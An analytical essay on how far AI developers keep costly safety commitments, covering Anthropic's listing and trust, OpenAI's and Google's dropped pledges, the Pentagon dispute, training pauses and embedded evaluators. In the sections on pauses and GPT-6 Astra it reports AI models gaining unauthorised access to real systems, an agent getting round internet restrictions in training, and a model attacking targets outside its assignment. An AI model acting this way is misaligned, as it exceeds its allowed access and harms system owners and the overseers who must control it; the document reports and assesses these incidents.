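Anthropic warned investors that its structure could cost them money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes a September draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic wrote that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of its shares. NDTV Profit reports a warning that Anthropic might delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its mission. Such warnings make a costly decision easier to defend, because shareholders can't claim they weren't warned. But Anthropic has only reserved a right to forgo profit, not promised to do so. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety.

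Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, a third above the offering price of $83, and ended the day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors would presumably have paid less if they had expected Anthropic to make large sacrifices for safety. They may have thought that such sacrifices were unlikely or would be small compared with Anthropic's growth, or that a reputation for safety would bring in customers, but the share price doesn't show which.

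The listing moved formal power away from investors. Before it, the founders had never had extra votes, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* noted, so other shareholders could in principle have outvoted them. Preferred investors also lost the power to choose a director against the founders' wishes. Technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia invested another $26 billion alongside the public offering, but they received Class N shares, which have no general vote.

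Going public also made it easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need at least 2% of the shares to bring such a case, and 2% of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion at the offering price. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. Shareholders who sued would probably lose, because the courts defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it. Someone who owns no shares can't sue on this ground, even if Anthropic's models harmed them.

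Other kinds of pressure grew. Anthropic must now report its earnings every quarter, and investors will compare them with analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at other companies in this setting. No outside shareholder can dismiss Amodei over a bad quarter, which should help, but a falling share price makes it harder to recruit and raise money, and it affects employees directly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Many of them can therefore now see each day what a delay might cost them.

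Anthropic's obligations to suppliers may limit it more than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing brought in most of another $107 billion, so it can afford a delay of several weeks. It might not be able to afford a pause of several years, because special classes of shares don't protect a company from having to pay its suppliers.

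### Do insulated guardians harm everyone?

People usually criticise mission guardians for doing too little. Guardians give way because they depend on management for information and the company depends on investors for money. Fried and Reiter accept this, but add that guardians may also do too much. They reason that a company can't reward guardians for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit, and that if investors can't remove guardians, no one stops them from acting rashly. They argue that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI hurt or endangered investors and also achieved the opposite of what the guardians wanted, a result they call "double trouble". They believe Anthropic has avoided this risk so far because its investors had a "kill switch", their name for the failsafe.

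The damage to the mission is clearest at Ben & Jerry's. Before 2021, the board could hope to influence each renewal of the Israeli licence. When the board tried to end the licence, it provoked Unilever into making the sales permanent. The harm to investors is harder to establish. Fried and Reiter note that during the dispute Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and its chief executive resigned. But in January 2022 investors also reacted badly to Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for a consumer health business, which was unrelated to the dispute.

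OpenAI's investors recovered quickly from the crisis over Altman's dismissal. Within a few months, buyers of employees' shares valued the company at about $80 billion, close to what they had been ready to pay before the crisis. Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI may have become less safe because safety-minded researchers such as Ilya Sutskever eventually left to start competing companies. That is plausible, and fits the earlier account of how turnover weakens a commitment. But Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, so he might have left even if the board had done nothing. The failed dismissal may have done more lasting damage by making it harder for any later board to try again.

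Fried and Reiter call the guardians at both companies "fully insulated" because investors had no legal power to remove them. But the guardians lost in both cases, because Unilever controlled the business that the Ben & Jerry's board was trying to direct, and OpenAI's staff could leave. One could therefore draw the opposite lesson, that these guardians failed because they had too little power to carry out their decisions. If the Ben & Jerry's board had been able to end the Israeli sales, it would have cost Unilever money but achieved its aim. The two cases show that it is dangerous for guardians to start a fight they can't win, but they provide less evidence about guardians with the power to enforce their decisions.

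A kill switch would also have done little for the mission in either dispute. If Unilever could have dismissed the Ben & Jerry's board in 2021, it would have avoided a long quarrel, and the ice cream would still be on sale in the territories. Guardians who know that investors can remove them will learn to object only when it costs investors little enough to tolerate. At an AI developer, the most important objection might be to releasing its most profitable model. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

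Three cases are too few to show how often such arrangements fail. If we treat them as a random sample, two failures out of three are compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 9% to 99%. We can also count failures per year. Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted 21 years before the open conflict, OpenAI's lasted four years after it took on investors, and Anthropic's trust has lasted three. That is two failures in about 28 years, or one every 14 years. At that rate, a company with no kill switch would have an 80% chance of going three years without a failure. Anthropic's record is therefore hardly any evidence that its kill switch works, especially as the trust chose only a minority of the board for most of that time.

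The trust's record so far fits the older criticism better, since it does not suggest that the trustees are eager to sacrifice investors' money. The trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, though the trustees may have agreed with the decision. It has since gained the power to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

Fried and Reiter's argument, published in May 2026, doesn't fit the share structure that Anthropic adopted that autumn. They expected investors to restrain the trust, but on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees now do, and their interests are mixed. Their shares are worth a great deal, but the founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and many in the group joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. They might protect the trust from outsiders who wanted to abolish it for profit. But the trust would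 be weakest, and an independent guardian most useful, if founders and staff had persuaded themselves that a profitable release was also good for the mission. The trust's best defence might then be publicity, since employees would have to overrule it in full view of customers and regulators.

Fried and Reiter also argue, independently of their three cases, that guardians at one or two developers may achieve little for society if other companies rush to take the business that a guarded company turns down. Anthropic raised the same problem about pausing alone. The effect of either measure depends on how much more dangerous the other companies are.

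### Foundation-owned companies

Denmark has much more experience of companies whose controlling owners answer to no investor. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but controls it with about three-quarters of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in a similar way. Both companies also have ordinary shareholders on the stock exchange. The foundations' boards can't sell control to the highest bidder or keep the profits for themselves, and a public authority supervises them.

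Evidence from foundation-owned companies counts against any broad claim that a company needs investors who can dismiss its controlling owner. Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen performed no worse than others. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Founders tend to give away companies that are already successful, which may explain some of these results.

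Fried and Reiter reply that Novo Nordisk has no serious conflict between mission and profit, and they are largely right. The foundation funds research with money from the company, so it can do more good when the company is more profitable. In October 2025 it forced a change of leadership, and the chair and six other directors left. It complained that Novo Nordisk had reacted too slowly to competition in weight-loss drugs, as an investor might have done. That episode doesn't show what the foundation would do if its purpose required the company to stop selling its best drug.

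The Danish companies are more useful as evidence about design. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) found that foundation-owned companies performed better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers, for instance by having fewer people in common. The result may not extend to safety, but it is a reason to worry about OpenAI, where nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from its management. However, Anthropic's trust has no public supervisor, while Danish foundations do and the two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's foundation.

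Carlsberg's history shows that even a very old controlling foundation can loosen its own rules when the company wants to grow. The Carlsberg Foundation dates from 1876, and for most of its history its charter required it to own more than half of the brewer's capital. In 2007 it changed the charter to require only a quarter of the capital and a majority of the votes, which let Carlsberg issue shares to help buy a large rival. The foundation kept control and still pays for scientific research, so it gave up little of its mission, but it has never had to choose between that research and the brewing business.

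## Decisions in which keeping an AI safety commitment was costly

Founders and trustees may have the power to hold a company to its promises, but we learn whether the company will keep a promise only when doing so becomes expensive. AI developers have faced several such tests since 2023. In each case, what they gave up is clearer than their reasons for doing so.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

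In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. Developers need computing power to train new models and serve customers, so the promise was expensive. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI moved the other members to different groups, saying that this would integrate their work more deeply into its research.

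Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team never came close to getting the promised 20%. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had not explained how it would calculate the 20%, so it could have argued that most of the computing power was due in later years, but that argument became hard to sustain once it closed the team.

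The pledge also became easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's supply tripled every year, a fifth of the original amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. In August 2024 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as the July 2023 promise, but it was a reinterpretation, because work such as filtering a chatbot's offensive answers could now count towards a pledge made for research on superintelligence.

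### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew it, and published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so the principles may have cost it less than the size of the contract suggests.

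The promise covered only technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Google could still sell general computing services to the armed forces, and in 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the promise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google replaced the promise with a commitment to human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

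Google formally revised its promise, and its reason could be sincere even if military work earned it nothing. But the change also opened a market, and five months later the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic won its contract while still restricting military uses of its models, so Google probably didn't need to drop its whole promise to win one. The promise had lasted more than six years, and a study that ended in 2024 would have counted it as still in force.

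### Shorter testing at OpenAI

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers had found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

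OpenAI had never promised a minimum period for testing, so shorter tests did not by themselves break a commitment. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained about a specific promise. In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had said it would test versions of its models that it had trained for misuse, to find out the worst a determined attacker could do with them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, with older models. If that is right, the company had stopped keeping its promise without saying so.

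The lapse ended in the summer of 2025. OpenAI postponed the release of two models with public weights to allow more safety tests, and it trained versions of them for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous they could become. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so skipping the test would have been hard to justify in this case.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the clearest example of a developer keeping its limits, although it kept only some of them. The contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department had been using Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, but in September 2025 it began to insist on using Claude for "all lawful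 uses". Anthropic then agreed to drop every restriction except two, according to its court filing, which is reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It still would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, or weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had also begun to distrust each other. According to Fortune (2026), an executive at Palantir, a defence contractor, interpreted an enquiry from Anthropic as disapproval of Claude's use in a military raid and told the Pentagon about it. Anthropic denied expressing any such concern.

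On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei publicly refused to lift the last two limits, which covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force the company to comply. He offered to help move the work to another supplier if the department preferred. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI is too unreliable for them, but accepted that they might one day be vital to national defence. Anthropic could therefore drop that limit without contradicting itself if the technology improved.

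On 4 March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It issued separate designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

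The majority in Washington had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges' fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that is open about the restrictions it enforces. If the ruling stands, other developers will have to expect that keeping a public limit on military use could cost them much more than the contract.

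Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

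The contract's full value was only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat, but its cost is uncertain. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business. But the day after the designation, Amodei (2026) reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it did not affect the vast majority of them. Both statements could be true, since nervous customers may leave even if the law doesn't require it, but Anthropic had a reason to play down the damage when speaking to customers and to stress it in court. The refusal also won the company some new customers.

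The Pentagon disputes how narrow the limits are. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms of service also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have been describing the terms for defence contractors, whereas the two limits come from Anthropic's negotiations with the department itself. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that American forces used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days of Amodei's refusal. Anthropic kept its limits at some cost, but doing so may therefore have had little effect on what the armed forces can do with AI.

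### Pauses in training and testing

In the summer of 2026, developers came under pressure from their own accidents. On 18 August, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares the latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

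On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also planned an independent review with METR.

In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents instead. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned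 for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions delayed the companies more than they reduced immediate revenue, since both could keep selling their existing models. A two-week pause uses up about 15% of a developer's three-month lead. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more expensive, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready to sell. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

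Only OpenAI's August pause was clearly connected to a published rule on safeguards for models that might have reached the Critical level. No earlier promise required the other decisions, such as Anthropic's six-week delay in November.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the model reaching the Critical level for cyber attacks. On 1 September it confirmed that the model was its first to reach that level. Two days later it began giving selected organisations access, and it planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyber attacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

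Security companies would pay for the model's cyber abilities, so restricting them costs OpenAI some sales. But OpenAI can sell everything else the model does, and it plans to widen access to them later. Its rules allowed the release if the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model, according to The Next Web. The result supports OpenAI's decision to restrict the model. OpenAI's promise depends on whether the filters on the public version are strong enough, which this test didn't measure.

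### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, speaking of "employee-like access". Such evaluators can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer to hide. The main risks for the company are leaked trade secrets and embarrassing findings. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

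Anthropic began to keep this commitment within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments. CNA reports that the team's six members have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions about risks, incidents or its practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may publicly object when it does.

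Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Another evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which helps businesses adopt Claude and so has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

OpenAI took about nine weeks to announce its programme, and offered less. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo's part is the easiest to examine because Apollo published the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may talk to, though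 Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This lets readers see where information is missing, although they still can't tell what it is.

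The other three assessors also have limited roles. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work.

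Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He said that Altman had overpromised and that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

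Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its obligations under the White House accord, which requires only an independent assessment, but has not kept Altman's pledge. OpenAI cited the accord in its announcement and did not mention the pledge. At the start of December, OpenAI had delivered a weaker version of what Altman had promised, and the assessors had not had time to finish. Transluce's six weeks could not end before late December, and Apollo's four months could not end before March 2027.

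### The decisions side by side

| Promise or decision | Cost of keeping it | What the company did | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of secured computing power for research on controlling superintelligence | Chips it could use for products | Reportedly never supplied the share, closed the team, and later widened the pledge to all safety work | Team members and others who spoke to journalists |
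| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Military contracts | Withdrew from one large bid in 2018, then removed the promise in 2025 | Anyone who compares the texts |
| OpenAI, 2023: tests of models trained for misuse | Later releases | Reportedly ran few such tests by early 2025, but ran them on its open models that summer | Journalists and a former employee, then OpenAI's own reports |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | A $200 million contract, and billions more by its own estimate | Refused to lift the limits | The Pentagon and two courts |
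| OpenAI, August 2026: stronger safeguards for a model that might be Critical | Two weeks of some training, and a delay to its largest run | Paused | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI, September 2026: no specific promise | Delay to its most capable models | Paused again | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI, September 2026: no specific promise | A product launch | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports |
| Anthropic, August 2026: no specific promise | Several weeks of some tests and training | Paused | Anthropic, which also planned a review with METR |
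| OpenAI, September 2026: adequate safeguards for a Critical model | Sales of its cyber abilities | Released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions | A British government institute tested the model's dangers, but OpenAI judged the safeguards |
| Anthropic, September 2026: access for outside evaluators | Exposure of secrets and mistakes | Gave METR broad access and others less | METR can publicly dispute redactions |
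| OpenAI, September 2026: "employee-like access" for evaluators | Exposure of secrets and mistakes | Gave four assessors narrower access | Assessors who published their terms |

Anthropic's refusal is the best verified of the kept commitments, because the Pentagon confirmed it while punishing the company for it. The training pauses are the hardest to check, because a developer can move computing power between projects and outsiders can't see how much work has stopped.

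### Principle or prudence

An action is evidence that a company cares about safety only if a company that cared solely about profit would have been less likely to take it. Suppose a developer is equally likely to care about safety for its own sake or only about profit. After a public accident, 95% of the developers that care about safety might pause, but so might 80% of the others, because another accident would be so expensive. Seeing a pause would then raise the chance that the developer cares about safety from 50% to only 54%. If the government threatens to punish a developer for caution, perhaps 80% of those that care about safety would stand firm, compared with 20% of the others, so seeing a developer stand firm would raise the chance from 50% to 80%. These figures are invented, but they show why the circumstances of a decision matter as much as what the developer gave up.

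OpenAI's pauses came when caution was prudent. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was already investigating the leading developers, and a senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September. California did not sue until November, but OpenAI could have foreseen a lawsuit. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may be slightly better evidence of principle, because it became public through a newspaper rather than an announcement designed to win praise, though companies sometimes leak flattering news.

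Official pressure probably also influenced the evaluator programme. In the sentence quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says only that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, but the article claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act. Anthropic promised its own programme before the accord, when no law required one, but after its models had been involved in several incidents.

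Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon is stronger evidence of principle because the government was punishing caution instead of demanding it. But giving way could have driven away employees who joined because they worry about AI, and damaged a reputation that helps the company win customers. Anthropic had also dropped its pause commitment only two days before the refusal. Pausing could have made it lose its place among the leading developers, while the two military limits affected a few uses and did not slow its research. The limits were also specific, and the Pentagon would have known at once if Anthropic had abandoned them. This contrast fits Schelling's advice to tie commitments to visible acts and leave little room for judgement.

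The dropped promises don't prove greed either. Hassabis and Manyika may sincerely believe that democracies need Google's help, and OpenAI may have thought safety researchers would achieve more working alongside other teams. But OpenAI's explanation covers only why it closed the team, not why it reportedly failed to supply the computing power before then.

A company's motive for keeping a commitment helps predict whether the commitment will last, mainly because circumstances change. A developer that pauses because investigators are watching will probably keep pausing for as long as they watch. After a few quiet years, its caution could fade, as NASA's did after Challenger.

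### Decisions that nobody hears about

We can't estimate how often developers keep their promises by counting these cases, because the public hears about only some of them. A developer may hold back a profitable model for safety reasons and say nothing, because an announcement would tell rivals what it can build. Developers also have no reason to announce that they turned away a customer they didn't want, but leaving out these refusals does little harm, because a developer that loses nothing by refusing hasn't had its commitment tested.

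Broken promises can also stay hidden. The public learned that OpenAI's safety team was short of computing power largely because the team's leaders resigned and people spoke to journalists. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company, so other lapses from that period may never have become public.

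The missing cases could bias the record in either direction. Suppose developers face 20 decisions in which keeping a safety promise is costly, and they keep it in 14, or 70%. If the public hears about three of the kept promises and five of the broken ones, developers will appear to keep 38% of their promises. If companies advertise ten of the kept promises and hide all but two of the broken ones, the figure will appear to be 83%. Developers do advertise the revenue they give up. In his statement about the Pentagon, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

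Evaluators inside the companies could find some of the hidden cases. METR's team at Anthropic has the broad access this would require. Apollo's access at OpenAI covers only agreed questions, models and periods, so Apollo could easily miss a shelved release or a skipped test outside those limits.

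## Experiments on how people judge hypocrisy and profit-seeking

When a developer drops a safety promise for money, the public may be angry at its hypocrisy, its profit-seeking or both. Psychologists can investigate this by showing different groups versions of a story that differ in one detail. If people condemn a company more harshly in the version where it made a promise, the promise probably caused the difference.

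### Hypocrisy as a false signal

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, proposed that people resent hypocrites for falsely making themselves look good when they condemn others. Someone who condemns a wrong implies that they don't commit it themselves. People might also dislike hypocrites for being inconsistent, for being weak-willed or for knowingly doing wrong.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies of why people dislike hypocrites. In the first, 619 online participants read stories about wrongs such as cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. They seem to have used the condemnation as a substitute for evidence about conduct. In the second study, condemning a wrong improved a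 character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". If this carries over to companies, a developer may improve its reputation more by criticising reckless AI development than by describing its own precautions.

The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Its 451 participants read about people who committed small wrongs, such as downloading music illegally or trying to get out of jury duty. Each character had earlier condemned the wrong, falsely denied committing it, or said nothing about it. The table shows the average ratings from this study and from a later replication with 338 participants. Higher ratings are more favourable.

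| What the character said before committing the wrong | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.8 | 46.7 |
| "I don't do that" | 36.2 | 36.1 |
| "That is morally wrong" | 32.1 | 34.6 |

The hypocrisy penalty, which is the difference between the first and last rows, was 12.7 points in the original study, or about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), and 12 points in the replication. The liars lost 8.6 points in the original, so about two-thirds of the penalty may simply be for misleading people. Those who condemned the wrong instead of denying it lost only 4.1 points more. In the replication this gap was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, though the sample was too small to rule out the original figure. The evidence that people punish hypocrites more than silent wrongdoers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they punish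 hypocrites more than liars.

The fourth study tested "honest hypocrites", who condemned a wrong but admitted at the time that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who committed the same wrong and said nothing about it. In the fifth study, hypocrites who instead admitted to an unrelated but equally serious wrong were not judged as leniently. This supports the false-signal theory, because only the relevant admission corrects the false impression.

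The admission came before the character had received any undeserved credit, so the result doesn't show that a company can avoid the penalty by announcing years later that its promise has changed. A warning that few people notice may not help much either, which is part of the dispute over version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP.

### Why people might punish false signals

Game theory can explain why disliking hypocrites could be useful. Suppose a vegan organisation wants to hire a committed vegan, but some applicants would pretend to be vegan to get the job. If pretenders risk nothing, every applicant will claim to be vegan, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim. If pretenders expect, on average, to lose more from exposure than the job is worth to them, only real vegans will make the claim. When one pretender in four is caught, the punishment must be more than four times the value of the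 job. Public anger then serves the same purpose as the bond that Schelling recommended, and sincere people lose nothing.

This would explain why someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat may still condemn a campaigner for veganism who eats it. The campaigner's false claim makes other people's claims less believable.

The model's applicants are either sincere or pretending from the start. A company that makes a time-inconsistent promise fits neither description, because it may have meant what it said and changed its mind when keeping the promise became expensive. Outsiders usually can't tell such a company from a pretender. Punishing both would still discourage companies from making promises they can't afford to keep, but it might also discourage some promises they would have kept.

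### Credit that nobody deserves

In *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020) argue that the false-signal theory is too narrow. They think people see hypocrisy whenever someone enjoys a moral benefit they haven't earned, such as a good reputation or a clear conscience.

To separate the two theories, they tested whether people see hypocrisy even when nobody is deceived. Across seven experiments with 3,468 participants, they described people who worked openly in a harmful industry and did good in secret. For example, someone who sold tobacco might donate anonymously to an anti-smoking charity or to an anti-obesity charity. Neither donation could improve his public image, but participants still saw him as more hypocritical when he gave to the anti-smoking charity, and those who saw more hypocrisy gave him less praise. Participants suspected him of trying to relieve his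 guilt about his job.

The British Psychological Society describes another experiment, in which participants judged a man who felt guilty about selling harmful opioids and gave money to the arts. They thought him more hypocritical if the gift relieved his guilt than if it didn't.

The two theories have different implications for an AI developer. If people object only to false signals, a developer can avoid the charge of hypocrisy by describing its conduct accurately. But a developer that openly builds dangerous systems while paying for research into their dangers could still look hypocritical if people object to undeserved benefits, particularly if its staff seemed to feel good about the arrangement. The second theory fits Habryka's complaint about the social acceptance that Anthropic's staff had gained.

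However, the tobacco experiments concern an unusual kind of hypocrisy, and they don't show that false signals are unimportant when someone does send them. A developer that breaks a public safety promise has usually sent a signal and gained credit from it, so both theories predict a penalty.

### When people overlook the gap

People don't always condemn a gap between words and deeds. In *From inconsistency to hypocrisy*, Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research and proposed that people condemn such a gap only if they notice it and interpret it as a claim to a moral benefit the speaker hasn't earned. If they find a better explanation, the speaker's earlier words may even help. Leaders who have promoted a good cause sometimes get more leeway when they appear to act against it, as long as they don't seem hypocritical. A developer's record on safety could therefore make people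 either more forgiving or angrier about the same decision, depending on how they explain it.

Culture affects how people explain apparent hypocrisy. In *Hypocrisy and culture*, Effron, Markus and colleagues describe an employee who promotes safety rules at work but privately ignores them. She may want a promotion, or to protect her colleagues from punishment. The researchers expected people to favour the generous explanation more often in cultures that define a person largely by relationships and social roles.

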